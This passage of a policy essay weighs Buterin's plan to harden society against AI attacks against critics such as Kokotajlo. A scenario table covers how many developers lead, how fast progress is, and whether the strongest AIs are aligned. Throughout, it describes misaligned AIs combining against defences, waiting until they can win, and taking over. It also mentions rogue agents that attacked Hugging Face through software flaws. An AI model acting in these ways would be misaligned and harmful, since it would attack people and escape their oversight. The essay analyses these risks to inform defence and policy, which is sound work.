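Buterin and his critics agree on more than the argument suggests. Kokotajlo accepted that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous, that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if defence is possible, and that later superintelligence would leave more room for defence. They differ mainly over how many developers will be near the front, how fast AI will improve and whether any of the strongest AIs will be aligned:

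| | At least one of the strongest AIs is aligned | None is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers, slow progress | It can help build and maintain defences, so an attack would probably fail | Defences make an attack harder and leave time to catch a plot, but people can't rely on AI to design them |
| Several developers, fast progress | Existing defences may hold until the aligned AI can respond | Only defences built earlier count, and the AIs may combine against them |
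| One developer, slow progress | Hardening mainly protects against criminals, and against the developer abusing its power | People may find the problem and switch the AI off before it can win |
| One developer, fast progress | The same, with less time to correct mistakes | Hardening may delay defeat or leave more survivors |

Buterin's plan fits the top left of the table and AI 2027's ending fits the bottom right. The number of developers now looks more favourable to Buterin's plan than it did in AI 2027, where one American company dominates. AI Futures Project put three American companies within a month of one another in its 2026 scenario, because several seemed to be competing for the lead. Kokotajlo is still pessimistic about speed. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of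 2028. He also thought it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions.

Policy can change these assumptions. The ten-year slowdown in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would move the world towards the top of the table, but perhaps only temporarily. Computing power and forbidden software techniques would accumulate during the delay. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a single secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week. Most countries couldn't even install a software patch that quickly, so they would have to rely on defences built during the delay.

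Some critics doubt that even the left column is safe. Shapira (2026) argues that with aligned superintelligence "the equilibrium is lethal". If he is right, the balance between attack and defence matters even after somebody solves alignment, and hardening may be necessary but not sufficient.

### What hardening achieves if the critics are right

Most attackers aren't superintelligent. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he worries less about criminals, terrorists and small hostile states, because defenders with more money and better AI can usually beat them. He said biological weapons might be an exception, because one terrorist with a good enough pathogen might be impossible to stop. In a survey described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to catastrophe by 2030, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and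 mass harm. The two risks may overlap, so adding the percentages could be misleading. Hardening against pathogens would be worthwhile even if it did nothing against a superintelligence.

Hardening also protects against weaker rogue AIs, which will probably appear first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 relied on flaws in real software. Having fewer flaws would prevent some similar attacks, and good monitoring would catch others early enough for investigators to learn what went wrong. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem, and argues that AI's value to a country depends on what remains after the losses from those incidents. This case for resilience doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence.

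Finally, hardening may give people more time. If a misaligned AI has to wait another year before it can expect to win, and people have a 5% chance each month of discovering its plans, they have a 46% chance of discovering them that year. But delay can also help the misaligned AI. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 has no rival and grows stronger while it waits. In the 2026 scenario, delay helps the aligned AI, which has more computing power and is improving faster. The extra months therefore help most if people use them to test the strongest AIs and can still shut them down.

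### False comfort and excuses for racing

Hardening could make the world less safe if leaders came to believe it made racing safe enough. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 30%, hardening would cut it to 27%, and a slowdown would cut it to 20%. A government that chose hardening instead of the slowdown would leave the risk seven percentage points higher. Company leaders might make the same mistake, or point to impressive defensive projects when critics asked them to stop racing.

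In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He thought that racing to beat China becomes more dangerous if safety depends on a balance of power, because the winner could leave everyone else unable to resist its AI if that AI turned out to be misaligned. He called his arguments speculative and warned against treating them as near-certainties.

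Other people may still use his arguments to justify racing, and nobody has measured how often hardening has this effect. Governments can reduce the danger by stating which attackers each measure should stop. A stock of respirators, for example, protects against an airborne virus and shouldn't count as evidence that a new model is safe to build. AI companies could also commit to running the same safety checks however well protected society becomes.

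Some kinds of hardening make a slowdown easier to enforce. Buterin points out that much of the technology for securing computer hardware could also help verify a treaty limiting advanced chips. Governments would need to develop this technology before they negotiate. In the 2026 scenario, inspectors can confirm that data centres aren't training new AIs, but AI Futures Project notes that this works only because people had invested in the technology beforehand.
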